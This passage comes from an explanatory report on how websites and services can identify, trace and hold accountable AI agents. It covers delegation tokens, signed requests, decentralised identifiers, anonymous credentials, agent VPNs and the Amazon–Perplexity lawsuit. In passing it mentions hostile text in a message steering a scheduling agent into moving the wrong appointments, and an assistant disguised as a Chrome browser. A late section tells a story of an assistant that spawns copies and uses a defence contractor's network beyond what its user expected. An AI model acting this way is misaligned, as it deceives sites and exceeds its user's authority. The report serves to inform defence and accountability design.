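Short lifetimes limit how long somebody can misuse a stolen token. The example tokens in RFC 8693 last for between one minute and one hour. A short lifetime also reduces the effect of a weakness in the exchange, which is that revoking an old token does not automatically revoke the new one. If the hospital revokes de Vries's original token at 09:15, the agent's token may keep working until 09:20, unless the hospital has built a way to pass on the revocation. If the agent's token were valid for a month, it could keep working for weeks.

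### A delegation token signed by the user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a version made for AI agents. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token contains information about the person. It comes from an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other services, and is the same kind that people already use to log in.
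- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It can hold a unique identifier as well as the agent's capabilities and known limits.
- The delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. It can also include an address where the service can record the agent's actions.

The person signs the delegation token, whereas under RFC 8693 the authorization server issues the combined token. The signature is meant to show that the person knowingly gave the agent the listed permissions.

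Giving a service a description of an agent's limits can prevent mistakes that permissions alone would not. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's basic credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that it cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the portal had received a description of this limit, it could have requested that a person review the video.

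Permissions are difficult to write in advance because an agent can do many different things. South and colleagues recommend listing the resources an agent may use, such as folders or databases, in a format that ordinary software can enforce. A user could write "allow access to the project folder but not the financial records", a language model could translate this into formal rules, and the user would approve them. The rules would hold even if a web page later misled the agent. The translation is a weak point. The model may misunderstand the request or be influenced by hostile text, and a busy user may approve the rules without reading them. South and colleagues leave it to future work to test how reliable such translations are.

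The design also has a privacy problem that matters for the VPN tools. Because the OpenID provider takes part in each login, it can learn which services the agent visits for the user. A patient who uses a disposable workspace so that no one can collect a list of the medical websites they visit might create that list at the provider. South and colleagues suggest giving the user a different identifier at each service and keeping fewer logs, but acknowledge that this adds complexity. They also expect users to have to sign in repeatedly as they authorise an agent at one service after another.

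### How far services have adopted delegation

The building blocks exist, but services have not settled on one way to use them for agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, finds that unmodified OAuth 2.0 pushes developers towards either impersonation, where the agent reuses the user's token, or API keys that grant broad access and rarely change. An API key is a password for software. Some systems keep the key in a vault, much as Vercel keeps credentials out of its sandboxes. But if the vault holds de Vries's credential, the appointment system still records her name.

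Engineers are still drafting common rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF from April, points out that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token. The appointment system might therefore be unable to interpret an actor field written by another company's server. The draft is not a standard and is due to expire on 1 November 2026. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites an earlier IETF draft on OAuth for agents that act on behalf of users.

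Survey evidence on adoption is indirect. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents behave like users, but don't follow the same rules*, a separate CSA report found that API keys, passwords and shared accounts remain common for agents, while newer methods are less widespread. In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents said they renew agents' credentials continuously or for each use, 9% said rarely or never, and 33% did not know. A frequently renewed token may not name both the user and the agent, so the share using full delegation could be well below 20%.

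Demand seems to be higher than use. When Baron asked which capabilities would most help organisations expand their use of agents safely, 45% of respondents chose a clear separation between agents' and people's identities, and 32% chose short-lived access for each task. Aembit, which helped write the questions, does business in this area, so the options may have favoured such answers.

### What a delegation token cannot prove

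An empty actor field does not prove that a person acted. In the log with delegation, the 09:02 entry looks like de Vries's own work, but an agent logged in with her password would leave the same entry. The hospital can trust the empty field only if it also keeps agents from using people's logins, which is difficult when an agent runs in someone's everyday browser.

A valid token also does not show that the user wanted a particular action. The scheduling agent is allowed to move appointments, so hostile text in a message could cause it to move the wrong ones. The token would be genuine and the log would correctly name the agent, but neither would reveal the attacker. Narrow permissions would protect the contact list but not the appointments.

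The actor's name is only as reliable as the agent's credential. If a thief copies the reminder agent's credential, the thief's program can appear in the log as the reminder agent. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. The log's readers also can't tell from the name alone which model or instructions the agent was using at the time.

Chains of agents are harder still. Suppose the scheduling agent asks a transport agent to rebook a patient's taxi, and the transport agent asks a taxi company's agent. Under RFC 8693, a token can record this chain by nesting the earlier actors inside its "act" field, but a service must base its decision only on the person and the current actor. The service also has to trust that the server that issued the latest token recorded the earlier steps correctly. *AI Identity* concludes that no production-ready standard lets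 every service in such a chain verify the authority back to the person who started it.

All of this works only on services that require a login. The lithium page on the hospital's public website has no login step at which the agent could present a delegation token, so the agent would need another way to identify itself there.

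## Signed requests, agent identifiers and pseudonyms that can be traced

On a page without a login, such as the hospital's lithium page, an agent can identify itself by signing its requests. The signature is made with a secret key, so a website can recognise the agent whatever IP address it uses.

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing requests in this way. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the September 2026 version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

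### How Web Bot Auth works

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce a new one.

Suppose the company behind the user's assistant owns the domain assistant.example. A signed visit to the lithium page would work like this:

1. The company creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a short file at a fixed address on assistant.example.
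2. Before the agent requests the page, its software assembles a text from parts of the request. The text includes the hospital's domain name, the directory's address, the time of signing, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key.
3. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the result with the request, in three extra headers.
4. The hospital's server reads the directory's address from one of these headers, fetches the directory over HTTPS and picks out the key with the matching code.
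5. The server rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part or used a different private key.

The server can store the directory instead of fetching it for every visit. If the server cannot reach the directory and has no stored copy, it should treat the request as unverified. Meunier and Major distinguish this from an invalid signature because a failed download is not evidence against the sender.

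The protocol allows an agent to sign the hospital's domain name without signing the page's address or the contents of a form. Anyone who obtains such a signature, for example by controlling a server that handles the decrypted request, can attach it to other requests to the hospital until it expires. A signature from a visit to the lithium page would also be valid on the booking form. Agents can prevent this by signing more of the request, and Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

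### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching a public key in the directory signed those parts of the request. If the directory is at the fixed address on assistant.example, whoever controls that domain vouches for the key. This is better evidence than the browser's description of itself, which any program can copy.

The signature does not show which user sent the agent, whether the user approved the request or whether the request is harmless. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then register another domain if the hospital blocks the first. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", so they do not try to prevent this. They also warn sites not to draw conclusions from a missing signature, since most requests from people and programs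 have none.

The site's software can also credit a request to the wrong company. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example, and the hospital's server stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names assistant.example as the directory. If the server looks up the key by its code alone, it will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and credit the request to the assistant's company. The protocol therefore requires servers to look up each key by both its code and the directory's address.

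A stolen key is harder to deal with. The company can remove it from the directory, but a server with a stored copy may keep accepting it until that copy expires, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's sample directory.

### Standards status and adoption in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is still an IETF working group draft, not a standard. Meunier and Major published the draft on 1 September 2026, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The working group's founding notice, the IETF's *WG Action*, describes the aim as letting automated programs prove that they belong to a particular company, developer or product. That aim does not include identifying users.

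Some engineers questioned the project early on. At a November 2025 meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first (IETF, 2025). Campbell suggested that mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, would require fewer resources.

Companies have started using the protocol anyway. Google signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks for them. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*, Google calls the signing experimental and tells sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, DNS checks and the agent's description of itself. OpenAI signs requests from one hosted browser, described earlier.

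Many sites will not have to check signatures themselves, because the companies that relay their traffic can do it for them. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that Akamai verifies signatures on its own servers and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the verified traffic. This makes adoption easier for a hospital with a small technical staff. But Akamai sells the service, and its description does not show how many agents sign their requests or how many sites act on the result.

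### Finding one user behind a shared signature

If every customer's agent uses the same company signature, the hospital can block all of them or none. In the booking case, blocking the assistant's company would stop the agent that took 60 appointments, but it would also keep every other patient from booking through that assistant.

Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports Cloudflare's example of this problem. Ezra, a personal assistant, runs errands for four clients. When a bank notices that one client is guessing passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. A shop with a disputed purchase cannot prove which client authorised it.

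Cloudflare and the identity company Tools for Humanity proposed the Trusted Agent Delegation framework on 5 November 2026. It offers several levels of user identification, so a site could tell users apart without always learning their names. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes one component, a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account among those using a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data that is hard to turn back into the original.

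Such a code is a pseudonym, and how well it protects the user's privacy depends on where the agent uses it. If the hospital and a pharmacy received the same code, they could link one patient's visits. A different code for each site would prevent this while still letting the hospital block one user. The framework is only a proposal. Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF, but that its members are unnamed.

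### Identifiers for individual agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) is an early proposal to identify each running agent separately. Each identifier belongs to one instance of a system, such as a single conversation with a model. In the lithium example, Monday's and Thursday's tasks could have different identifiers even though the same assistant performed both.

An investigator could use an instance identifier to trace an entry in the hospital's log to the matching session at the model provider, if the provider has recorded which account the identifier belongs to. The identifier's lifetime also affects privacy, because one that lasts for months can link visits much as a cookie does.

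The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed instance identifiers, verifiable digital identities and systems of user permissions. It concluded that these frameworks were at an early stage and that it was too soon to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale. Open problems included costs, compatibility with existing systems and resistance to tampering. Much of the 2026 work consists of drafts, designs and experiments, so it does little to change that assessment.

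### Decentralised identifiers

The schemes above rely on a domain name or a provider's records. The owner of a decentralised identifier (DID) instead creates it from a public key, without asking a central registrar. The DID leads to a document that lists the owner's public keys and contact points. The owner proves control of the DID by signing with the private key.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that DIDs suit agents better than centrally issued identifiers such as email addresses, because people can copy, start and retire agents within seconds, across platforms that do not trust one another and share no registrar.

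DIDs are easy to create, which is also their main weakness. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. One person can therefore pose as a thousand agents, which is known as a Sybil attack. A DID alone lets the hospital recognise the same key again, but gives it no reason to trust the key's owner.

The usual remedy is a verifiable credential, a signed statement about the owner of an identifier. A professional body could sign a statement that a DID belongs to a licensed pharmacist, and the pharmacist's agent could present it to the hospital. The hospital must trust the professional body, so the system still depends on authorities, though not on a single one for everyone.

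Ramil and colleagues want an identifier to cover more than a key. Their framework combines a code computed from the model's files, a record of how the agent behaves, a DID, and a time-limited delegation from a person. They object that an earlier scheme by Huang and colleagues stores that code only as a description approved by an outside issuer, so an operator could get approval for one model and secretly run another. Ramil and colleagues would look for such a swap by comparing the agent's behaviour with its declared model.

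This check may be difficult to apply to the assistants that most people use. Users of a hosted model do not have its files and cannot compute the code, so the provider would have to supply it. A legitimate update could also change the agent's behaviour. Ramil and colleagues' mathematical proofs of several security properties rely on assumptions about the cryptography and the systems involved.

### The case for "no anonymous agents"

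Many companies that sell identity systems want every agent to have a known owner. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) cites Okta, Ping Identity, Descope and authID as examples. These vendors register each agent, tie it to a verified person or organisation and let the operator audit its actions continuously.

It helps to know who operates an agent, because an operator who loses one can easily start another. If the hospital knew who operated the booking agent, it could call that person to get the appointments released, without waiting for the police. It could also refuse that person's next agent. A shop or bank could consider an operator's record before accepting a large order.

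He and colleagues oppose the position but concede much of this. They write that without an identity that lasts across agents, a platform cannot ban the person behind them, reputations do not build up, and repeat offenders go unnoticed.

One objection to disclosing users' names is that it gives many companies information they do not need. A user who reads about lithium on ten websites would leave their name with all ten. Any of them could sell the information, lose it in a breach or use it to set prices. A hospital needs a name if an agent causes harm, but it does not need the name of every visitor to a public page.

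An employer has good reason to know which of its staff runs each agent in the payroll system, and the vendors mainly sell to such organisations. But on the public web, the same rule would require more identification from people who use agents than from people who open the page themselves. The vendors also profit from the rule. He and colleagues treat the vendors' marketing material as evidence of commercial practice, not of agreement among researchers.

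### Split-knowledge binding in China

He and colleagues describe a Chinese system that ties an agent to a verified person without giving that person's name to the websites the agent visits. They call the method split-knowledge binding, because two government bodies each hold half of the information needed to identify the person.

Registration works as follows for an individual:

1. The user opens an application from the State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to China's economic planning agency. It sends the user to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
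2. The ministry checks the user's identity, including the face, and returns a reference number to SIC. The number always stands for this person at SIC, but the ministry gives other organisations different numbers for the same person.
3. SIC gives the user a DID without learning the user's name.
4. The user installs an MCP server from SIC, and the agent creates a key pair. SIC records the public key and issues a credential that links it to the DID.
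5. When a service demands proof, the agent uses the credential to show that a verified person stands behind it. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of the call.

A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), issues each agent an address that looks like an email address. The table shows how the information is split.

| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
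|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person behind each reference number | Which agents the person has registered |
| SIC | The agents behind each reference number | The person's name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location on the network | Who the agent belongs to |
| The service the agent visits | The agent's identifier and its recorded calls | The reference number and the person's name |

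Suppose the hospital in the booking case had required this proof. To trace the agent, it would give its record of the calls to a legal authority, which would demand the agent's reference number from SIC and then the name behind that number from the ministry. Only the legal authority would have both answers. It would not need the VPN company's logs, because the trace starts from the agent's key, not its IP address.

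He and colleagues wrote their paper before the system's public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, and it contains no data on use, misuse or tracing. The first author heads a company that helped build the system and owns part of the venture that operates it, and the others work for institutions connected to it. They disclose these interests and are unusually open about the design's weaknesses, but they are still insiders describing an untested system.

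### How the tracing power could be abused

The division protects the user if only one of the two databases leaks. SIC's records list the agents and the ministry's list the names, so a thief who copied only one set could not match agents to names. A dishonest employee at either body would face the same limit.

It offers much less protection against the state. Both bodies belong to the Chinese government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the authorities can lawfully compel both. Each demand requires a valid legal document, but no technical barrier stops an official from answering a demand without one. The two bodies could also combine their records outside any legal process, and He and colleagues have to assume that they won't.

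Detecting abuse would be difficult. Each body may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs, since doing so would reveal the identities that the system is meant to protect. The system also does not notify the person who is traced. He and colleagues argue correctly that two demands leave more evidence than one, but that evidence has little value if nobody may compare the logs.

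The authorities could also extend tracing from serious crime to minor offences or routine surveillance. He and colleagues recommend independent oversight, public statistics and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, but the system does not include these safeguards.

A trace can also lead to the wrong person. A criminal could pay somebody to pass the face check once and then register any number of agents in that person's name. And a hospital that has been harmed can learn the operator's name only if the authorities agree to investigate.

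SIC can also block a person's credentials without needing a name, if an authorised government agency formally requests it. Services that require proof then reject that person's agents. He and colleagues say the rules on appeals and on which agencies may make these requests are still unsettled. Registration is voluntary under present law, but if most services began to require the proof, a blocked user would have few alternatives.

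The agents are also less anonymous to websites than the paper's title implies. An agent uses the same public identifier at every service, which makes it pseudonymous by the definitions used earlier. A hospital and a pharmacy could therefore combine their records into a shared history of its visits. He and colleagues admit that the agent's actions may reveal the user, for example if it books appointments for one household.

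### A signed request through a VPN

An agent can hide its user's IP address and still prove which company or key it belongs to. The signature is in the encrypted part of the request, which a VPN server passes on unchanged. If a tool like Bitdefender's sent a signed request through Tokyo, the hospital would receive a Japanese exit address and a valid signature from assistant.example. For this reason, Meunier and Major list shared and changing addresses among the uses of their protocol.

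Signing can reduce the harm from sharing an exit address. If another customer has misused the address, the hospital can accept the request based on its signature and keep blocking other traffic from that address.

However, a signature can let a site link sessions that a disposable workspace is meant to keep separate. Suppose the user's agent has its own key and uses it on a hospital's website to read about lithium on Monday and kidney function on Thursday. The tool has deleted Monday's cookies and changed the exit address, but the hospital can link the two visits by the key. Unlike an ordinary cookie, the key is the same on every site, so the hospital and a pharmacy could match their records directly.

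Replacing an agent's key may not stop websites from linking its new requests to its old ones. Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by its directory's address, and the protocol lets the agent change keys and still be recognized. To prevent this linking, the user also needs a new directory address.

If all the company's customers share a key, the signature reveals only that the visitor uses the company's assistant, which a site may be able to infer from the agent's fingerprint anyway. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service, and warn that a key tied to one person makes tracking possible.

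A shared key is practical for agents in the cloud, where the company controls the machines. If the private key were stored on users' laptops, any customer could copy it and sign requests in the company's name. Each laptop would need its own key or would have to request every signature from the company's server. In the second case, the company would normally learn which sites the agent visits.

The directory can also reveal visits, because when the hospital's server fetches a user's personal directory, whoever runs that directory learns that the agent has probably just contacted a hospital. If thousands of customers share a directory and the hospital already has a copy, the operator learns almost nothing about any one customer.

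### Single-use and anonymous credentials

A user could avoid these links by creating a new key and directory for every task. The hospital would then have no history for the key and no reason to treat the agent better than an unsigned visitor. An anonymous credential is meant to solve this by proving that a trusted issuer has approved the holder, without identifying the holder.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system of this type for the web. It would let a site separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic, and limit how much an agent sends, without tying a request to a particular sender. The July 2026 draft is an individual proposal, but the working group took it seriously enough to schedule 40 minutes for it at a July meeting, the same as for Web Bot Auth (IETF, 2026).

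One established way to build an anonymous credential is the blind signature, in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it. In a small invented example, the assistant's company publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33.

1. The agent chooses the token 5 and a random number, 2. It disguises the token by multiplying it by 2³. The result is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and the agent sends this 7 to the company.
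2. The company checks that the user has an account and has not exceeded a daily limit. It signs by raising 7 to its secret power: 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The agent removes the disguise by dividing 28 by its random number, 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on the token 5.
4. The agent shows the hospital 5 and 14. The hospital uses the public number to check them: 14³ leaves 5, which matches the token.

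The company has seen 7 and 28, and the hospital has seen 5 and 14. Because only the agent knows the random number, the two organisations cannot match their records even if they cooperate. Anyone could break this example by hand, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add further protections.

If the company had issued 20 tokens per account each day and the hospital had required one for each booking, the agent in the booking case would have stopped at 20 appointments. The hospital would not have needed to know who the user was. The table compares this approach with the others, based only on what the credential itself reveals.

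| What the agent presents | Can the hospital link Monday's and Thursday's visits? | Can the hospital block this user alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A signature from a key that all customers share | No | No |
| A signature from the user's own key | Yes, and it can compare records with other sites | Yes, until the user sets up a new key and directory |
| A pseudonym that differs for each site | Yes, but it cannot compare records with other sites | Yes, if the user cannot easily get a new pseudonym |
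| A new single-use token for each visit | No | No |

The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that the hospital cannot recognise an agent that has misbehaved. Reporting the token to the company does not help either, because the company does not know whose it is. The limit of 20 bookings reduces the damage but does not help the hospital find the user responsible.

Tokens also create work and new risks. The hospital has to remember which tokens it has accepted, or an agent could spend the same one repeatedly. If a token is valid at many sites, they need a shared list of spent tokens. Users can sell their tokens or have them stolen. Tokens give weak privacy protection if few people use the issuer. The protection is also weak if an agent spends a token a second after collecting it, because the company and the hospital could match the times. Tokens don't hide the agent's fingerprint or the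 personal details it types into a form.

A credential that an agent shows more than once needs a different kind of cryptography. He and colleagues point to a flaw in the current design of the European Union's digital identity wallet. Under EU law, issuers need permission to track how people use their credentials, but the issuer's signature stays the same each time the holder presents a credential, so an issuer that cooperated with a website could recognise its signature and identify the user.

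Cryptographers have also designed anonymous credentials that a designated party can trace after misuse. To reduce the risk of abuse, a system can divide the tracing key among several organisations so that, for example, any three of five have to cooperate. A single official could not then reveal a name, even with a legal order, because the calculation would require three shares. He et al. concede that this protects against abuse better than China's division between two agencies. But the five organisations would have to store and replace their shares securely for years, and a legitimate trace would fail if three of them were unavailable. If one government appointed all five, it might still be able to make three of them cooperate.

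## Whether a separate network identity makes an agent accountable

Even if an investigator learns who sent the agent that took 60 appointments, the hospital may get neither an explanation nor compensation. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

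Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the definition fits the booking case. The actor is the user who sent the agent, or perhaps the company behind the assistant. The forum is whoever has a right to an explanation, such as the hospital or a court. It would ask why the agent kept booking and why nobody stopped it, then decide whether the user had been careless. The user might then face consequences, such as losing access to online booking or paying for the unused appointments.

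*An Interactionist View of Accountability* groups these parts into three steps: giving an account, debating and judging it, and enforcing the result. It also quotes the political scientist Olsen, who counts establishing facts and assigning causality as part of accountability. Attribution is part of this early stage, because the hospital cannot question a person it has not found.

He and colleagues argue that when an agent causes legal harm, only a reliable way to trace the action to a definite legal person has legal force. They compare this with monitoring agents, publishing agents' track records, and blocking harmful actions in advance. All three are useful, but a hospital could monitor an anonymous agent's every step and still have nobody to sue. The argument favours the kind of system that He and colleagues helped to build. It is convincing for compensation, because somebody has to pay,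 but less convincing for prevention, because a daily limit on bookings works without identifying anyone.

Finding a name is not enough to hold someone accountable. The name may belong to somebody a criminal paid to register, and even the right person may refuse to explain the agent's actions or may live beyond the reach of the courts.

### The argument suggested by the marketing

The publicity for agent VPNs can leave the impression that they help with accountability. Spelled out, the argument would be:

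1. Agents often borrow people's identities, so their actions look like those people's own.
2. A separate connection separates the agent from the person.
3. An observer can therefore tell the agent's actions from the person's.
4. The right party can therefore be made to answer for them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey of organisations reasonably supports the claim about borrowed identities, and the claim about separation is true of network addresses. But "identity" means a credential in the first claim and an address in the second.

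Bitdefender's announcement makes this switch between two sentences. It cites the Alliance's finding about logins, that agents borrow workload identities, shared accounts and people's credentials, then warns that without separation every task remains tied to the user's IP address. De Vries's name stayed in the log even when the agent's address changed.

On a public page without a login, the address matters more, but most observers still cannot use it to tell agents from people. The hospital receives a request from a VPN server that people may also use. A fingerprint might show that an agent sent the request, but the agent would have the same fingerprint without the VPN.

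Even if every exit address belonged exclusively to agents, the hospital would learn only that some agent had visited, not whose it was. Bitdefender's tool is designed to remove the connection between a request and the user's home IP address. That connection is one of the few leads a victim has to the person responsible, so the tool makes it harder to trace an agent to that person.

Bitdefender promises privacy and a way past geo-blocks, but its announcement never mentions accountability. Ciprian Istrate, who runs operations for its consumer products, says users can be confident that "their identity and activity stay protected", a promise a company can keep without helping anyone trace an agent.

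FutureFive comes closer to making the argument. Its article discusses the product as part of a wider debate about access control and audit trails, and describes a "separate actor" with "its own limited access". The tool does not limit what the agent may do with the user's accounts, but a reader could easily think it does.

### Where separation helps

When the booking agent has a separate address, the hospital has no reason to blame or block a flatmate who has never used the assistant. Questioning the wrong person is a failure of accountability, so the separate address is a benefit even to someone who cares only about accountability.

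Separation can also help users work out which requests their agent made, if the tool keeps the short log described earlier. If the hospital complained about a request, the user could check whether the agent had been using that address at the time, then admit or dispute the request. Bitdefender does not mention such a log in its announcement.

An employer can make better use of this idea because it controls the network. A hospital could route all its agents through one exit address that staff cannot use. The appointment system's log would then separate the agents' actions from de Vries's, even if they shared her login. The hospital would also be a suitable forum, since it can demand an explanation from its staff and its software suppliers. But the method works only if the address is stable and the agents cannot take another route. Unlike separate credentials, it also does not show which agent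 acted.

Users have the best claim to a separate network identity when they research something sensitive. Under Bovens's definition, an actor owes an explanation to a particular forum, not to everyone who observes it. A person who reads about lithium on a hospital's website owes its web team no explanation, so hiding their home IP address during ordinary reading doesn't reduce accountability. But the tool has to hide the address before anyone knows how the agent will behave.

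### Costs for websites and other VPN customers

Few websites would try to trace a badly behaved price-comparing agent through an internet provider or a VPN company. It matters more to them that they can no longer slow down one household without affecting strangers.

If the hospital in the booking example blocks the exit address, it shuts out the user whose agent misbehaved and the 399 other customers sharing that address. Cloudflare's figures on carrier-shared addresses suggest that this kind of harm is real, but they do not measure how much agents harm other VPN customers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

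When a website blocks an address because of an agent's traffic, the agent's user may hardly notice, because the tool can open the next tunnel at another address. A user who lets an agent flood a website from a home connection risks losing access to that website, which is one ordinary reason to restrain the agent. A changing exit address weakens that reason because it shifts most of the risk to other people.

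An agent that appears to switch countries may also break a service's terms. An airline may accept an agent comparing flight prices from four countries, while a streaming service may forbid customers to disguise their location. If a user has accepted such a term and the agent breaks it, the service will probably treat the breach as the user's own and may close the account.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

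A US lawsuit has tested who acts when an agent visits a website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes an August 2026 ruling in the case as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents may access online platforms for their users.

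The case is almost the reverse of the VPN problem. Comet runs on the user's computer and works in the user's account, so Amazon knew which customer was involved but not whether the customer or the assistant was clicking. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Perplexity chose not to disclose the assistant in the browser's user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Amazon alleged Perplexity had designed Comet to pass as Google Chrome. A separate IP address would not have given Amazon the information it wanted.

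Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. A district judge banned the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the ban before it took effect. The court overturned the ban on 4 August.

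The judges concluded from how the assistant works that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using one. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the claim under California law failed with the federal one because both depend on who gained or caused the access.

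The court limited its ruling to "access" under these laws and the facts before it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort, the law of compensation for harm. A footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

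The result could differ for other designs. National Law Review mentions agents whose provider contacts the website from its own servers (cloud-hosted agents fit this description) and agents that act without a specific instruction. Norton's VPN for Agents might raise a similar question if its containers run on Norton's machines, although Norton supplies the connection and not the model that controls the agent.

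On 10 September, the appeals court left its August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint relies more on contract law than hacking law, and in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted.

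Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, on 20 September. Constantin reports that Amazon's complaints include that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and that it appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. That addresses a concern about passwords, but not the complaint that Muse does not identify itself.

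At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut parts of the amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court had yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity was liable.

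After the August ruling, a website with a complaint may have to pursue the user if the user is the one who accesses the site. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in his comments on McCarthy's post where this leaves Perplexity's customers, since Amazon might bring claims against them. Amazon can identify a customer from the login, but on a site without a login, a VPN hides the user's IP address, which is one of the main clues to who they are.

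Companies that help users get around blocks may also be held accountable. Goldman describes a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, a company whose software bought scarce tickets. He understands that ticket brokers operated the software while RMG relayed their requests through many of its own IP addresses to avoid blocks, although he calls the facts murky. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. An agent VPN also relays requests through its seller's addresses, so the case suggests a legal risk for sellers. But agent VPNs have many harmless uses, so the case doesn't establish how a court would rule on them.

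### Thin and thick identity

The law also has to deal with agents that work in groups. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A user lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, which consult another company's model, several small open-source agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's Wi-Fi. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which program approved the connection or for whom.

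Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity links an AI's action to the human it acted for. They compare it to the rules requiring banks to know who their customers are. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals.

Holding people liable depends on thin identity, because a court must know which agent acted and who sent it before it can ask whether anybody was negligent. It may still find that nobody was. A user who tapped "Yes" to faster internet might reasonably have expected the assistant to stay off other people's networks, while the mapping service might have been careless in calling those networks public.

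People have a reason to avoid thin identity even if they intend no harm. Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who creates or uses an agent risks liability, and so would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Someone may buy a VPN only for medical privacy, but it also makes their agent's actions harder to trace. If identification is voluntary, the users most likely to cause harm are also likely to go without it.

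Thick identity would let the law act on the agent itself. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is necessary because the human may be dead, penniless or in another country, and because even a careful person cannot foresee or watch every decision. They compare agents to a shop's employees. If an employee kills someone, the law punishes the employee and not only the employer, because the employee was best placed to prevent the killing. An agent that needs money or computing power for its goals might likewise avoid harmful acts if it stood to lose those resources. This deterrence works only if the sanction reaches the agent that did the harm.

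A separate connection provides neither kind of identity. It removes a clue to the human behind the agent. It is also a poor way to count agents, because all 17 copies in the story could use one tunnel, and a single agent in Bitdefender's tool can use eight exit locations at once. The tunnel also closes within minutes, but an agent's identity would have to last long enough for a later sanction to affect the agent.

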